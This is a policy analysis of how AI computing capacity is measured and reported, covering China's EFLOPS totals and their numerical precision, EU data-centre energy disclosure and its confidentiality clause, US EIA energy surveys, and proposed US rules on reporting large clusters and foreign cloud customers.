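Shenzhen's plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, is the clearest because it gives a separate precision for each category. Its three targets add up to 41 EFLOPS, but the sum means little because it mixes precisions. The ministry's 2023 plan nevertheless defines total compute as the sum of the three categories.

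The next table, based on Nvidia's specifications, shows how precision affects the rated performance of the 100,000-H100 cluster from earlier sections and the number of H100s that would add up to China's 1,590 EFLOPS.

| Precision | 100,000 H100s | H100s needed for 1,590 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, general-purpose circuits | 6.7 EFLOPS | 23.7 million |
| Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format, matrix circuits | 49 EFLOPS | 3.2 million |
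| 16 bits | 99 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| 8 bits | 198 EFLOPS | 0.8 million |
| 8 bits with sparsity | 396 EFLOPS | 0.4 million |

An operator could therefore raise the cluster's figure 59-fold without buying a chip. The effect also occurs with AMD's MI308X, a chip for the Chinese market, which performs 233 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 466 trillion at 8 bits.

The first row is also evidence against the claim that all the totals are in ordinary 32-bit operations. If they were, China would have needed almost 24 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. The H20s that Nvidia was allowed to sell there are slower than H100s at 32 bits, so China would have needed even more of them. The intelligent compute total is probably in 16-bit operations, as in Shenzhen.

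If so, the ministry may have changed its convention after 2023. The 1,590 EFLOPS it reported for 2025 is 15 times the 105 EFLOPS it had planned, and an H100's rating also rises 15-fold between the first and third rows of the table. Other chips' ratings rise by less, and China did build a lot of computing capacity in those years, so a change of precision can account for only part of the difference.

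The total also rose oddly fast in the last quarter of 2025, by about 536 EFLOPS, compared with 292 in the next quarter. At 16-bit precision, 536 EFLOPS is equivalent to 540,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production for the whole year. Operators may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or the yearly census may have included centres that the previous total had missed. The five-year plan may also define the figure differently from the press conferences.

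### What the 2026 standards change

Two new technical standards could make the figures more consistent. YD/T 6693-2026, in force since June 2026, lists indicators for the computing capability of mixed hardware in a network. GB/T 47514-2026, in force since 1 November, covers ways of measuring compute. According to Li and colleagues, it includes static methods, which use a chip's specifications, and dynamic methods, which measure the chip while it runs. It also covers how to convert figures for different chips to a common scale.

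The "T" in both names means the standards are recommended, so neither requires operators to report anything. The second took effect after the end of September, too late for the latest total. If the ministry starts using measured performance, its total could fall sharply even with no fewer chips in use, and it would have to recalculate earlier years to show a trend.

### Nominal and deliverable compute

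All the official totals appear to be nominal, meaning they add up the chips' rated speeds. Customers get less computing power than this because chips wait for data from one another, slow down when they overheat, and fail. For example, the Chinese chip maker Muxi sells a C500 card that can be linked by fast connections in groups of two or four. A server with eight of these cards has to pass data between groups over a slower connection, but its nominal speed is still eight times that of one card. Operators can also report more computing power than they have.

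Li and colleagues calculated the 74% gap for the MI300X and the 31% gap for the Ascend 910B by comparing two scores for each chip. The first is a weighted average of five specifications (16-bit speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of links between chips, and energy efficiency), with the H100 set to 1. The second comes from the company's own tests.

| Chip | 16-bit speed relative to H100 | Datasheet score | Tested score | Datasheet compared with test |
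|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 10.5% higher |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 74.2% higher |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 31.1% lower |

The sizes of these gaps depend partly on the scoring. The researchers based the weights on industry experience, and the MI300X gets almost a third of its datasheet score from its large memory. If the score counted only 16-bit speed, the gap would be 49% instead of 74%.

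The Ascend 910B's tested score of 0.74 is hard to believe. It means the chip does about three quarters of the H100's work with 38% of its speed and 48% of its memory bandwidth. Of the chip's specifications, only its memory size is at least 74% of the H100's. The score could be right if the test jobs made poor use of the H100, but outsiders cannot check the test records. The company also has an interest in the result, since four of the ten servers in its trial use this Ascend chip.

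Still, the specifications alone show that peak speed can understate what a chip can do as well as overstate it. Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, so it adds little to a total in EFLOPS. But its memory bandwidth, which often matters more for generating text, is 19% higher than the H100's. China's total may therefore understate how much inference its H20s can do.

### Idle capacity

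Idle chips count in full towards the national total. The best evidence on them is the Alibaba study that Li and colleagues cite, which covered 155,410 GPUs over six months. Alibaba had allocated only 68% of the GPUs to jobs, partly because it held some in reserve. A scheduling system raised the share to 93%, which shows that much of the idle capacity could be used.

If 68% of the country's chips were allocated and ran at 40% of peak speed, the 2,592 EFLOPS would deliver about 705 EFLOPS on average. The true figure could be lower, since Alibaba has more customers and better engineers than a new data centre in a remote province. It could be higher if other companies have adopted similar scheduling systems.

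The government mostly tracks a cruder measure, rack occupancy, which Beijing's glossary defines as racks in use divided by total racks. The 2023 plan called for extra scrutiny of new projects in areas where occupancy was below 50%, so officials evidently considered empty data centres a risk. In 2026 MIIT and four other government bodies gave occupancy more weight when scoring "green" computing facilities, according to 法治网's *2026年度国家绿色算力设施推荐工作启动* (2026). But an occupied rack may hold idle servers, and most racks were built for ordinary computing. 华龙网's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026) put the number of standard racks at 15.56 million, 43% more than in June 2025, while intelligent compute had more than tripled.

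China can be short of compute even when some capacity is idle. *算力经济发展研究报告(2025年)*, a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, or 中国信息通信研究院), a research institute under the ministry, said that the market shortfall was still widening. Developers may be short of fast chips in large clusters while older chips in small clusters find no customers. A national plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect the public compute of leading companies through shared platforms by 2026 so that customers can find spare capacity.

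A new billing rule might eventually produce better figures on use. In a notice published on 4 December, 工业和信息化部 (2026) told provincial regulators to watch for billing errors through monitoring platforms, technical spot checks or company reports. The notice covers chip-hours and the tokens that customers buy from language models. The ministry also asked companies to work out a standard billing unit. The rule is meant to protect customers and does not require anyone to compile total billed use. But regulators that can check metered use would have a much better source on demand than rack occupancy.

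### Comparison with outside estimates

If the official total counts 16-bit operations, it is fairly close to outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that China had about 10% of the world's AI compute, or 2 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. The official 1,590 EFLOPS comes to 1.6 million H100-equivalents at 16 bits, but at 8 bits it would be only 0.8 million, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

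Epoch AI's estimates by source add up to a similar figure. Huawei's production in 2025, Cambricon's sales and the Nvidia chips China bought legally come to about 960,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips add between 300,000 and 1.6 million, for a total of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 million. The official figure is within that range but well above the total without smuggling. Some operators may therefore be reporting smuggled chips, which would be easy because the form covers the chips' speed but not their origin. Huawei's earlier production and chips from smaller Chinese makers could also account for some of the difference.

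Old hardware probably explains little of the difference. The official total can include chips from before 2022, which Epoch AI's country estimate leaves out, but these older chips are slow. Half a million V100s would add only about 63 EFLOPS, or 4% of the official total for 2025.

Scope can matter much more. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), from 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT), gives two totals for 2023, one of 230 EFLOPS for data centres and one of 435 EFLOPS for six years of server shipments, wherever the servers had gone. About 290 EFLOPS of the larger total, or two thirds, was intelligent compute. If a quarter of data-centre compute was intelligent, as the ministry had planned for that year, the smaller total included only about 58 EFLOPS of it. Machines in offices and small server rooms explain some of the five-fold gap in intelligent compute, but the two counts may also use different precisions.

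Forecasts are also hard to check. In 2024 CCID Consulting expected total Chinese compute to pass 360 EFLOPS by 2026, according to 环球网's *算力布局加速,多家公司盈利持续提升*. The ministry now reports seven times that amount for intelligent compute alone, but readers cannot tell how wrong the forecast was without knowing the scope and precision behind each number.

Local officials and operators also have reasons to report high figures. Operators seeking customers, subsidies or approval for their next building gain little from a low figure. The 2023 plan provides for a national index that evaluates computing capabilities, and cities advertise their results. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, claims 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for intelligent computing, and first place in a national ranking of green compute, according to 廉 (2026). The city also set aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including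 vouchers for buying compute.

These motives do not prove that anyone has inflated the numbers. Hohhot's claim is plausible if it refers to 16-bit performance, since the satellite-based estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, in the same municipality, is about 80 EFLOPS. The national total also falls within the margin of error of outside estimates. But that margin is wide, mainly because of smuggling, so even a 30% exaggeration could go unnoticed.

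## Energy reporting by data centres in the European Union and the United States

Electricity is easier to measure than the number of AI chips, because meters record it and utilities usually bill for it. The European Union has required data centres to report their energy use since 2024. The United States ran voluntary pilot surveys in 2026 and proposed a national survey that November. The EU does not ask how much of the electricity goes to AI, and the US agency responsible for the surveys has not announced that it will. The reported figures can therefore narrow the range of plausible estimates of a country's AI compute, but they are not enough to determine the amount.

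### What European operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets the details and applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 360 H100s and their servers.

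The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year. Each report covers the previous calendar year. If a member state has its own reporting scheme, operators send their figures there and the scheme passes them to a European database. Otherwise, operators enter the figures in the database themselves. An operator with several data centres on one campus must file a separate report for each.

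| Subject | What operators report | What the Commission publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, opening date | Number of data centres, by size |
| Resilience | Amount of spare power and cooling equipment | Nothing |
| Size | Installed IT power, floor area | Total IT power |
| Energy | Total consumption, consumption by IT equipment, renewable energy | Total consumption, average efficiency and renewable share |
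| Water and heat | Water used, waste heat reused | Total water use, averages for both |
| Computing capacity | Server performance score, storage in petabytes | Nothing |
| Data traffic | Volume and bandwidth, in and out | Nothing |

The published efficiency figure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A site that uses 120 gigawatt-hours a year, 100 of them in its IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. PUE measures the energy used for cooling and other overheads relative to IT energy, so a site with ten servers can have the same PUE as one with 100,000 chips.

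The energy figures have a firmer basis than most data on AI compute. Operators measure how much electricity their computers use at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that feed the servers. They must keep a record of the meters used, and retain it for at least ten years. An inspector could compare the meter readings with the electricity bill.

The server performance score is designed for ordinary servers rather than for measuring AI compute. It comes from SERT, a standard test that runs routine tasks on a server's processor, memory and storage. None of these tasks involves training or running a neural network. Where no test result exists, operators may look up a value by the part number of the server's central processor (CPU). The score for a server with eight H100 accelerators would therefore depend mostly on its CPUs. The form has no field for the number or type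 of accelerators. It also classifies data centres by who runs the equipment rather than by what the equipment does.

### What the reports leave uncertain

Operators filed reports in 2024 and 2025, and a third round was due in May 2026. The regulation requires the Commission to publish how many data centres reported, but not how many had to, so readers need an outside count of eligible data centres to work out the response rate. Without that rate, they cannot tell whether a rise in the totals reflects higher consumption or more reporting. Suppose 400 of a country's 1,000 eligible data centres report a combined 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) one year, and 600 report 15 TWh the next. Reported consumption has risen by 50%, even if no data centre has used any more electricity.

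*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (AIT, Borderstep and EY, 2025), a report for the European Commission, analyses the first round of reporting by data centres. It treats the sites that reported as a sample and uses a shortlist of priority indicators.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the reporting rules. In the first round, operators could omit energy, water, heat and renewable figures if they explained the technical reasons. An operator that cannot determine the power demand of its installed equipment may instead report the maximum the building can support. A building that can support 100 MW but holds only 50 MW of computers could therefore be entered as either figure. Operators must indicate which one they used, but the published total for each country combines both kinds.

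The rule on computing capacity requires operators to report the equipment in place "as of 31 December of the reporting year". If this is taken literally, a company filing in May 2025 would have to describe the servers it will have that December. The Commission presumably meant the year the report covers, but two companies could interpret the wording differently and report their capacity for dates a year apart.

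Operators of colocation data centres sell space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers, so the operators may not know what those servers are. The regulation lets them collect figures from customers anonymously. During the first two reporting rounds, they could also report capacity for part of the floor if they estimated the share it covered.

### How Europe's figures became confidential

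The Directive exempts trade secrets from publication, but Article 5(5) of the Commission's regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all figures for individual data centres confidential, on the grounds that they affect commercial interests. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU. An operator may still publish its own figures.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that the clause came from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's proposal with the final text of Article 5(5) and a related passage in the preamble, and finds the wording almost identical. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* names Video Games Europe, another industry group, as a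 third supporter of the clause.

It is normal for companies to propose wording in a public consultation, and officials may adopt a suggestion because they agree with it. The clause's origin does not make it wrong, but it means that the companies with the greatest interest in confidentiality helped decide which information would stay confidential. In its December draft, the European Commission (2023) had itself listed consumers among the groups that need reliable information from data centres.

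Ten legal experts told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar quoted in IViR's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret*, objects to its "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and wants officials to decide case by case what deserves protection. According to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, members of the European Parliament have since asked the Commission to remove the clause. They rely partly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

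Irion's approach seems sensible because the items on the form differ greatly in sensitivity. If a single AI developer occupies a whole data centre, rivals can roughly estimate the developer's compute there from the site's yearly electricity use. The same figure for a colocation site with 200 customers reveals almost nothing about any of them.

### The revision of 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a draft revision published in March 2026, would make some information about individual sites public. From August 2027, the database would issue a yearly label for every data centre that had reported, and anyone could look it up. The label would grade the site's PUE and water efficiency. The confidentiality clause would still cover everything not on the label.

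Under the draft, the database would warn users when an entry looked wrong, for example because two figures contradicted each other, and national schemes would have to run the same checks before passing their data on. These checks can catch mistakes, such as a site reporting more energy use for its computers than for the whole building, but not a false figure that is plausible. The draft does not require audits, but the Commission would consider certification or auditing in a review by March 2029.

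Operators would no longer have to report data traffic, a requirement that had caused difficulties for parts of the industry. This would be a small loss for measuring AI compute, since a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks while sending little data out of the building. Data centres that serve only defence and civil protection would be exempt from all reporting.

The draft had a placeholder, "[x] TWh", in place of the EU's total data-centre energy consumption for 2023, the year covered by the first round of reports. Officials may have planned to insert the figure later.

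The consultation ended on 23 April 2026, and the European Commission planned to adopt the revision by the end of June. The EU's legal database marks the 2024 regulation as "changed" but still lists the May 2024 text as the current consolidated version, so the entry does not show whether the labels have become law.

### The American survey that a court stopped

The United States Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's statistical agency for energy, first tried to survey a similar industry, cryptocurrency mining, which fills warehouses with specialised computers that run almost continuously. EIA had no reliable figures on the miners' electricity use, and in January 2024 it announced a compulsory survey that would run for six months.

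Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency must normally invite public comments and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, before it sends out a survey. EIA got emergency approval, which let it skip the comments. It argued that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging miners to expand while cold weather strained the grid.

The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency, that EIA had greatly underestimated the work involved, and that the survey demanded confidential business information. The next day Judge Alan Albright, of the federal court in Waco, Texas, temporarily blocked the survey because he found that the plaintiffs were likely to win. EIA settled about a week later, agreeing to abandon the emergency survey, destroy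 any answers it had received, and start again with a public comment period.

The case concerned EIA's decision to skip the normal procedure. The court never made a final ruling on whether EIA could compel miners to report their energy use if it followed that procedure. EIA already requires answers from energy producers and from utilities, which must report their electricity sales and prices every year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). But the settlement showed the agency that a rushed survey could leave it with no data at all, and it has moved much more slowly on data centres.

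### The pilots of 2026

On 25 March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that run data centres in these areas and asked each to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

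Answers were voluntary because EIA used a "generic clearance", an advance permission from OMB to test questionnaires on condition that nobody had to respond. Using it was quicker than seeking approval for a compulsory survey, but made the results much less useful as statistics. A company with 20 data centres could meet the request with figures for one, and might well pick the most efficient. EIA also asked different subsets of the questions in different places, to reduce the work.

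Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a compulsory annual survey. EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)" once the agency has evaluated the pilots (EIA, 2026). A second group of pilots would cover at least three more states.

In that letter, Abbey said he expected to finish both groups of pilots "no later than September 30, 2026", but he gave no date for the compulsory survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), a press release about his answer from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, put the survey and the date in one sentence, so a reader could easily take September as the deadline for the survey rather than the pilots.

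EIA then proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) found no published results from the pilots at that point, so outsiders do not know how many of the 196 companies answered. A separate survey in Texas suggests that the number may be low. *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (Martinez, 2026) reports that less than a third of companies answered a state agency's questions about how much water their data centres use. At that rate, EIA would have heard from about 65 companies or fewer.

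Even a poor response to the pilots would have been of some use, because they were meant to find out which questions companies can answer accurately. EIA can learn from a blank that a question was unclear or that companies do not keep the figure. The blanks would be more useful if EIA published them along with the answers, because other governments designing such a survey must also decide what to ask.

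### The proposed national survey

Form EIA-872 would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, enough for about 720 H100s with their servers. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, taking an estimated 12,200 hours in total, or less than nine hours and about $830 per response. In 2027, the agency would collect figures for the previous year and publish only totals. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs OMB's approval.

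EIA's proposal does not specify whether companies would have to answer, although Abbey's letter referred to a mandatory survey. The notice also does not list the questions.

| | EU database | EIA's 2026 pilots | Proposed Form EIA-872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Not specified |
| Smallest site | 500 kW of IT power | Not specified | 1 MW of IT power |
| Coverage | Every eligible data centre | 196 companies in the first group, at least one site each | About 1,400 responses a year |
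| First year of data | 2023 | Not specified | 2026 |
| Separates AI from other computing | No | Not among the listed topics | Questions not yet public |

The two official counts would also differ because they treat campuses differently. EIA's definition includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). In the EU, a campus may contain several data centres that report separately. A group of four buildings could therefore count as one site in American statistics and four in European ones, which makes total electricity use safer to compare than the number of data centres.

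Until the survey produces results, American figures come mostly from models. *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centres used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory's latest report, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%.

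Smith and colleagues start from the number of machines shipped, estimate how much electricity each uses in a year, and add cooling. They note that their input data came from three commercial research firms, including Omdia. Epoch AI also used Omdia's estimates to assign Nvidia's chips to Microsoft and Meta, so anyone who used the laboratory's electricity figures to check chip estimates might be comparing Omdia's work with itself. EIA's long-term outlook relies on assumptions too. In its highest-demand scenario, the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, Utility Dive reports. A survey of metered consumption would provide an independent check on all of these figures.

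### A second source from the utilities

A law signed on 3 December 2026 should give the United States another set of figures (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). It will require utilities to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, according to a sponsor's summary cited by Edwards (*What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). 商傳媒 reports that EIA will have to add computing sites to Form 861, its existing survey of utilities.

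Together, the two surveys could be more valuable than either alone, because utilities and data centre operators have different interests and would report the same electricity. If utilities sold 300 TWh to data centres and operators reported using only 250 TWh, EIA would know that something was missing. Some of the difference would have innocent explanations, such as sites below the 1 MW threshold.

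Many new data centres generate power on site, which utilities' sales figures don't include. A utility survey could miss nearly all the electricity used at Colossus 2, for example, because it comes from gas turbines. Abbey's letter lists on-site generation among the topics of the pilots, so the operators' survey may capture this electricity.

Federal regulators have also approved a plan for utilities to report customers that use at least 50 MW to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒. A 50 MW site could run about 32,000 H100s. The register would help grid planners, for whom a few huge customers matter most, but it would leave out many smaller clusters.

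### From electricity to AI compute

Suppose a data centre's computers use 87.6 GWh in a year, an average of 10 MW. To estimate its compute, an analyst has to know which kinds of machines it contains and how heavily it uses them. The next table is based on an assumed average draw of 70% of peak power and the power per chip from the satellite studies.

| What the data centre contains | H100-equivalents |
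|---|---|
| Ordinary servers only | 0 |
| H100s using a tenth of the electricity, ordinary servers the rest | about 1,000 |
| Huawei chips, in the same mix as at Horinger | about 6,900 |
| H100s only | about 10,300 |
| Blackwell chips only, as at Colossus 2 | about 16,800 |

All five use the same amount of electricity. If the machines draw only 50% of their peak on average, each of the last four figures is 40% higher. The mix of machines matters most, but neither the EU's country totals nor EIA's published plans would reveal it.

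Energy figures are more useful as an upper limit on AI compute. Leaving aside idle chips and newer, more efficient models, a country cannot have more AI compute than its data centres' electricity use would support if every computer in them were a Blackwell. This limit is too loose to help where most data centres do ordinary work, but it is much tighter for a single site that clearly exists for AI. A public meter reading would have shown how far Colossus 2 was from the gigawatt that Musk had announced. The European Commission may already hold such readings for sites that researchers have photographed, but it cannot release them to test the researchers' methods.

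Electricity use also understates growth in compute when chips become more efficient. If an operator replaced H100s like those at Colossus 1 with the Blackwell chips used at Colossus 2 and kept its electricity use constant, it would gain 64% more compute, but its reported energy use would not change.

A chip's power draw also does not measure how much useful work the chip does. A cluster running at 20% utilisation, the level Nvidia found in its own cluster, could double its useful output without doubling its electricity bill.

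Asking operators to report the energy use of AI servers separately would remove the largest source of uncertainty. In their March letter to EIA, published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the senators asked how much energy AI servers use compared with general cloud computing. Abbey's reply lists "server metrics" and types of data centre among the pilots' topics, but not this comparison, which the EU form also omits. EU operators that keep their AI servers in separate halls may already have the necessary readings, since they must measure consumption at each uninterruptible power supply before adding up the results.

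The split would be harder to obtain from other operators. A colocation company may know how much power each customer draws without knowing which machines draw it, and a cloud provider's GPUs may switch between AI and other work. Asking for the consumption of all servers with accelerators, whatever they are used for, would be easier. This would include some graphics and scientific work and leave out AI that runs on ordinary processors. But operators could identify the machines from an inventory, without investigating what their customers do.

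### Burden, security and public interest

The companies' objections so far concern site figures in general, and would apply more strongly to a figure for AI servers alone. Their main objection is commercial, because a data centre's energy use reveals more about its tenants' capacity as chips account for more of its consumption. This is a reasonable argument against immediately publishing figures for a site with one tenant, but a poor one against reporting them confidentially to a statistical agency. Both the EU database and EIA's proposed survey protect individual answers.

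The burden of reporting is real but easy to exaggerate. EIA estimates that each response costs about $830, which is small for a company that operates megawatts of equipment. However, this is the agency's own figure, and cryptocurrency miners disputed its estimate for them. The first report costs more than later ones if a company has to install meters. In Europe, national rules add to the work, and the industry association EUDCA warns that operators need to know each country's requirements as well as the EU's. Before the first round, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked the Commission to limit reporting to the indicators already listed in the Directive, citing legal uncertainty. The Commission kept its longer list but allowed operators to leave out some items at first.

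Security is a good reason to withhold some items. The EU form includes the amount of spare power and cooling equipment at a site, which would help a saboteur work out how many components must fail before the computers stop. Yearly energy consumption would be far less useful to a saboteur, but a blanket confidentiality rule covers both.

Supporters of disclosure mostly argue that data centres impose costs on other people. Warren's office complains that utilities build new lines and power stations for data centres and recover much of the cost through everyone's bills, while the contracts are often confidential and local officials may have to sign non-disclosure agreements. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, draws a comparison with the 1970s, when Congress responded to energy shortages by giving the government powers to collect data from energy companies. The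 case for giving regulators site-level figures is strong, since they have to decide who pays for a particular substation or power line. Publishing the same figures would let residents check those decisions, but for a site with one large AI tenant, it could also reveal how much compute the tenant has.

Delaying publication would reduce that commercial risk, as it would for other compute figures. Residents could still use a site's consumption from two years ago to check whether the data centre had used as much power as its owner forecast when asking the utility for a new line.

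## The US proposal to make companies report large computing clusters

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to collect the figures that energy surveys leave out. Under Executive Order 14110, owners of very large computing clusters would have to report each cluster's location and computing power. Developers of the most advanced AI models would have to report on their training and safety tests. The department sent developers one compulsory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

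### How large a cluster had to be

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set temporary thresholds that the department could replace. A developer had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. An owner had to report a cluster if all its machines were in one data centre, its network carried more than 100 gigabits per second, and its theoretical peak for AI training reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The EU's threshold for notifying the Commission about a model is one-tenth of the US threshold for models.

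The order did not specify a numerical precision, so the number of chips needed to reach 10²⁰ depends on which precision a company uses. The next table covers Blackwell chips like those at Colossus 2, using the dense speeds and power per chip from earlier sections.

| Chip | Number at 16 bits | IT power | Number at 8 bits | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 140 MW | 51,000 | 70 MW |
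| Blackwell | 40,000 | 86 MW | 20,000 | 43 MW |

In 2023, reaching the threshold at 16-bit speed would have taken about 100,000 H100s, at a cost of roughly $3 billion. A company can now reach it with 40,000 Blackwell chips for about $1.6 billion, or with half as many chips if 8-bit speed counts.

The choice of numerical precision could have decided whether a company had to report. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 have a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, 1% below the threshold. Their peak at 8 bits is almost twice the threshold.

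Colossus 2 now has about 11 times the threshold speed at 16-bit precision and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under three days. Smaller sites have also passed the threshold, and the sites in Epoch AI's database average roughly 160,000 H100-equivalents.

The order required the department to update the thresholds regularly, which would keep the number of reporting companies small but make growth hard to measure. Each time the department raised the threshold, some clusters would drop out of the total while still running. A fixed threshold would also distort the growth figures. If an owner replaced 60,000 H100s with 60,000 Blackwell chips, its reported compute would rise from zero to 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, although its real compute had grown only 2.5-fold.

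### The quarterly reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The proposal specified that measurements of computing performance exclude sparsity and count a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, but it still did not specify the numerical precision. It also raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so a cluster spread over several sites could count.

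Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, companies would e-mail BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
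4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

BIS said its questions would cover training plans and their security, who held the finished models, the results of safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. This list omits the location and computing power of clusters, although the order required companies to report both. BIS could still have asked about them because the list was not exhaustive, but the draft suggests that officials had thought more about models than about clusters.

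BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with less than nine hours per response for the proposed American energy survey. Most of the time would probably have gone into the questions about models, since companies that spend billions of dollars on a cluster already know how many chips it contains.

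The lower estimate of zero is odd, because BIS had sent out its compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, more than seven months before the proposal. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning advanced models, so it may have missed cluster owners that only rented out their machines. The proposal includes none of the survey's results.

### Legal basis and secrecy

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises to study whether American industry can support national defence. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that BIS already surveys industries under this law, but companies have to answer only when it sends them a survey. The proposal would have made reporting automatic.

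BIS argued that manufacturers were building AI into military equipment, surveillance devices and security software, so the government needed to know which companies could develop advanced models. The argument is fairly strong for counting clusters, which are industrial capacity much like shipyards. It is weaker for requiring regular reports on the safety of commercial models, because such reports look more like regulation than an industry study. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the argument.

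The Act also prohibits the government from publishing what it collects unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A collection of unreleased safety tests, security measures and cluster locations would be a valuable target for foreign spies. A leaked list of clusters alone would do less harm, since the largest are visible in satellite images.

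### Identifying foreign cloud customers

A separate proposal would have produced customer-level figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer company. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

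The report would be due within 15 days and would include the customer's name, address and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the main type of chip. It would not include the number of chips, but an analyst could estimate it:

chips ≈ operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds)

For example, a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s over 45 days would need about 130,000 chips at 40% utilisation, or 173,000 at 30%. BIS could also ask the provider for the actual number.

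Providers would have had to send BIS an annual certificate stating how many customers they had and listing their foreign resellers. Providers treat the number of foreign resellers as proprietary, so BIS did not know it and could not estimate the cost per reseller. BIS estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American companies. The lower figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing.

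The proposal would have missed much of the trade that most concerns export control officials. It excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers, and it covered independent foreign companies only if they resold an American provider's services or operated in the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two Chinese companies that rented Blackwell chips elsewhere in Asia. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to rent 15,000.

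Even if their chips had been in American data centres, neither Tencent nor INF Tech would have met the order's temporary test for such reports, which required both a training run of 10²⁶ operations and a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Tencent's chips reach about 37% of that speed at 16 bits, but at 40% utilisation they could still complete such a run in about 11 weeks. INF Tech's chips would need almost a year and a half. A customer could therefore have avoided the test by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. BIS planned to set its own technical conditions later and could have closed this gap.

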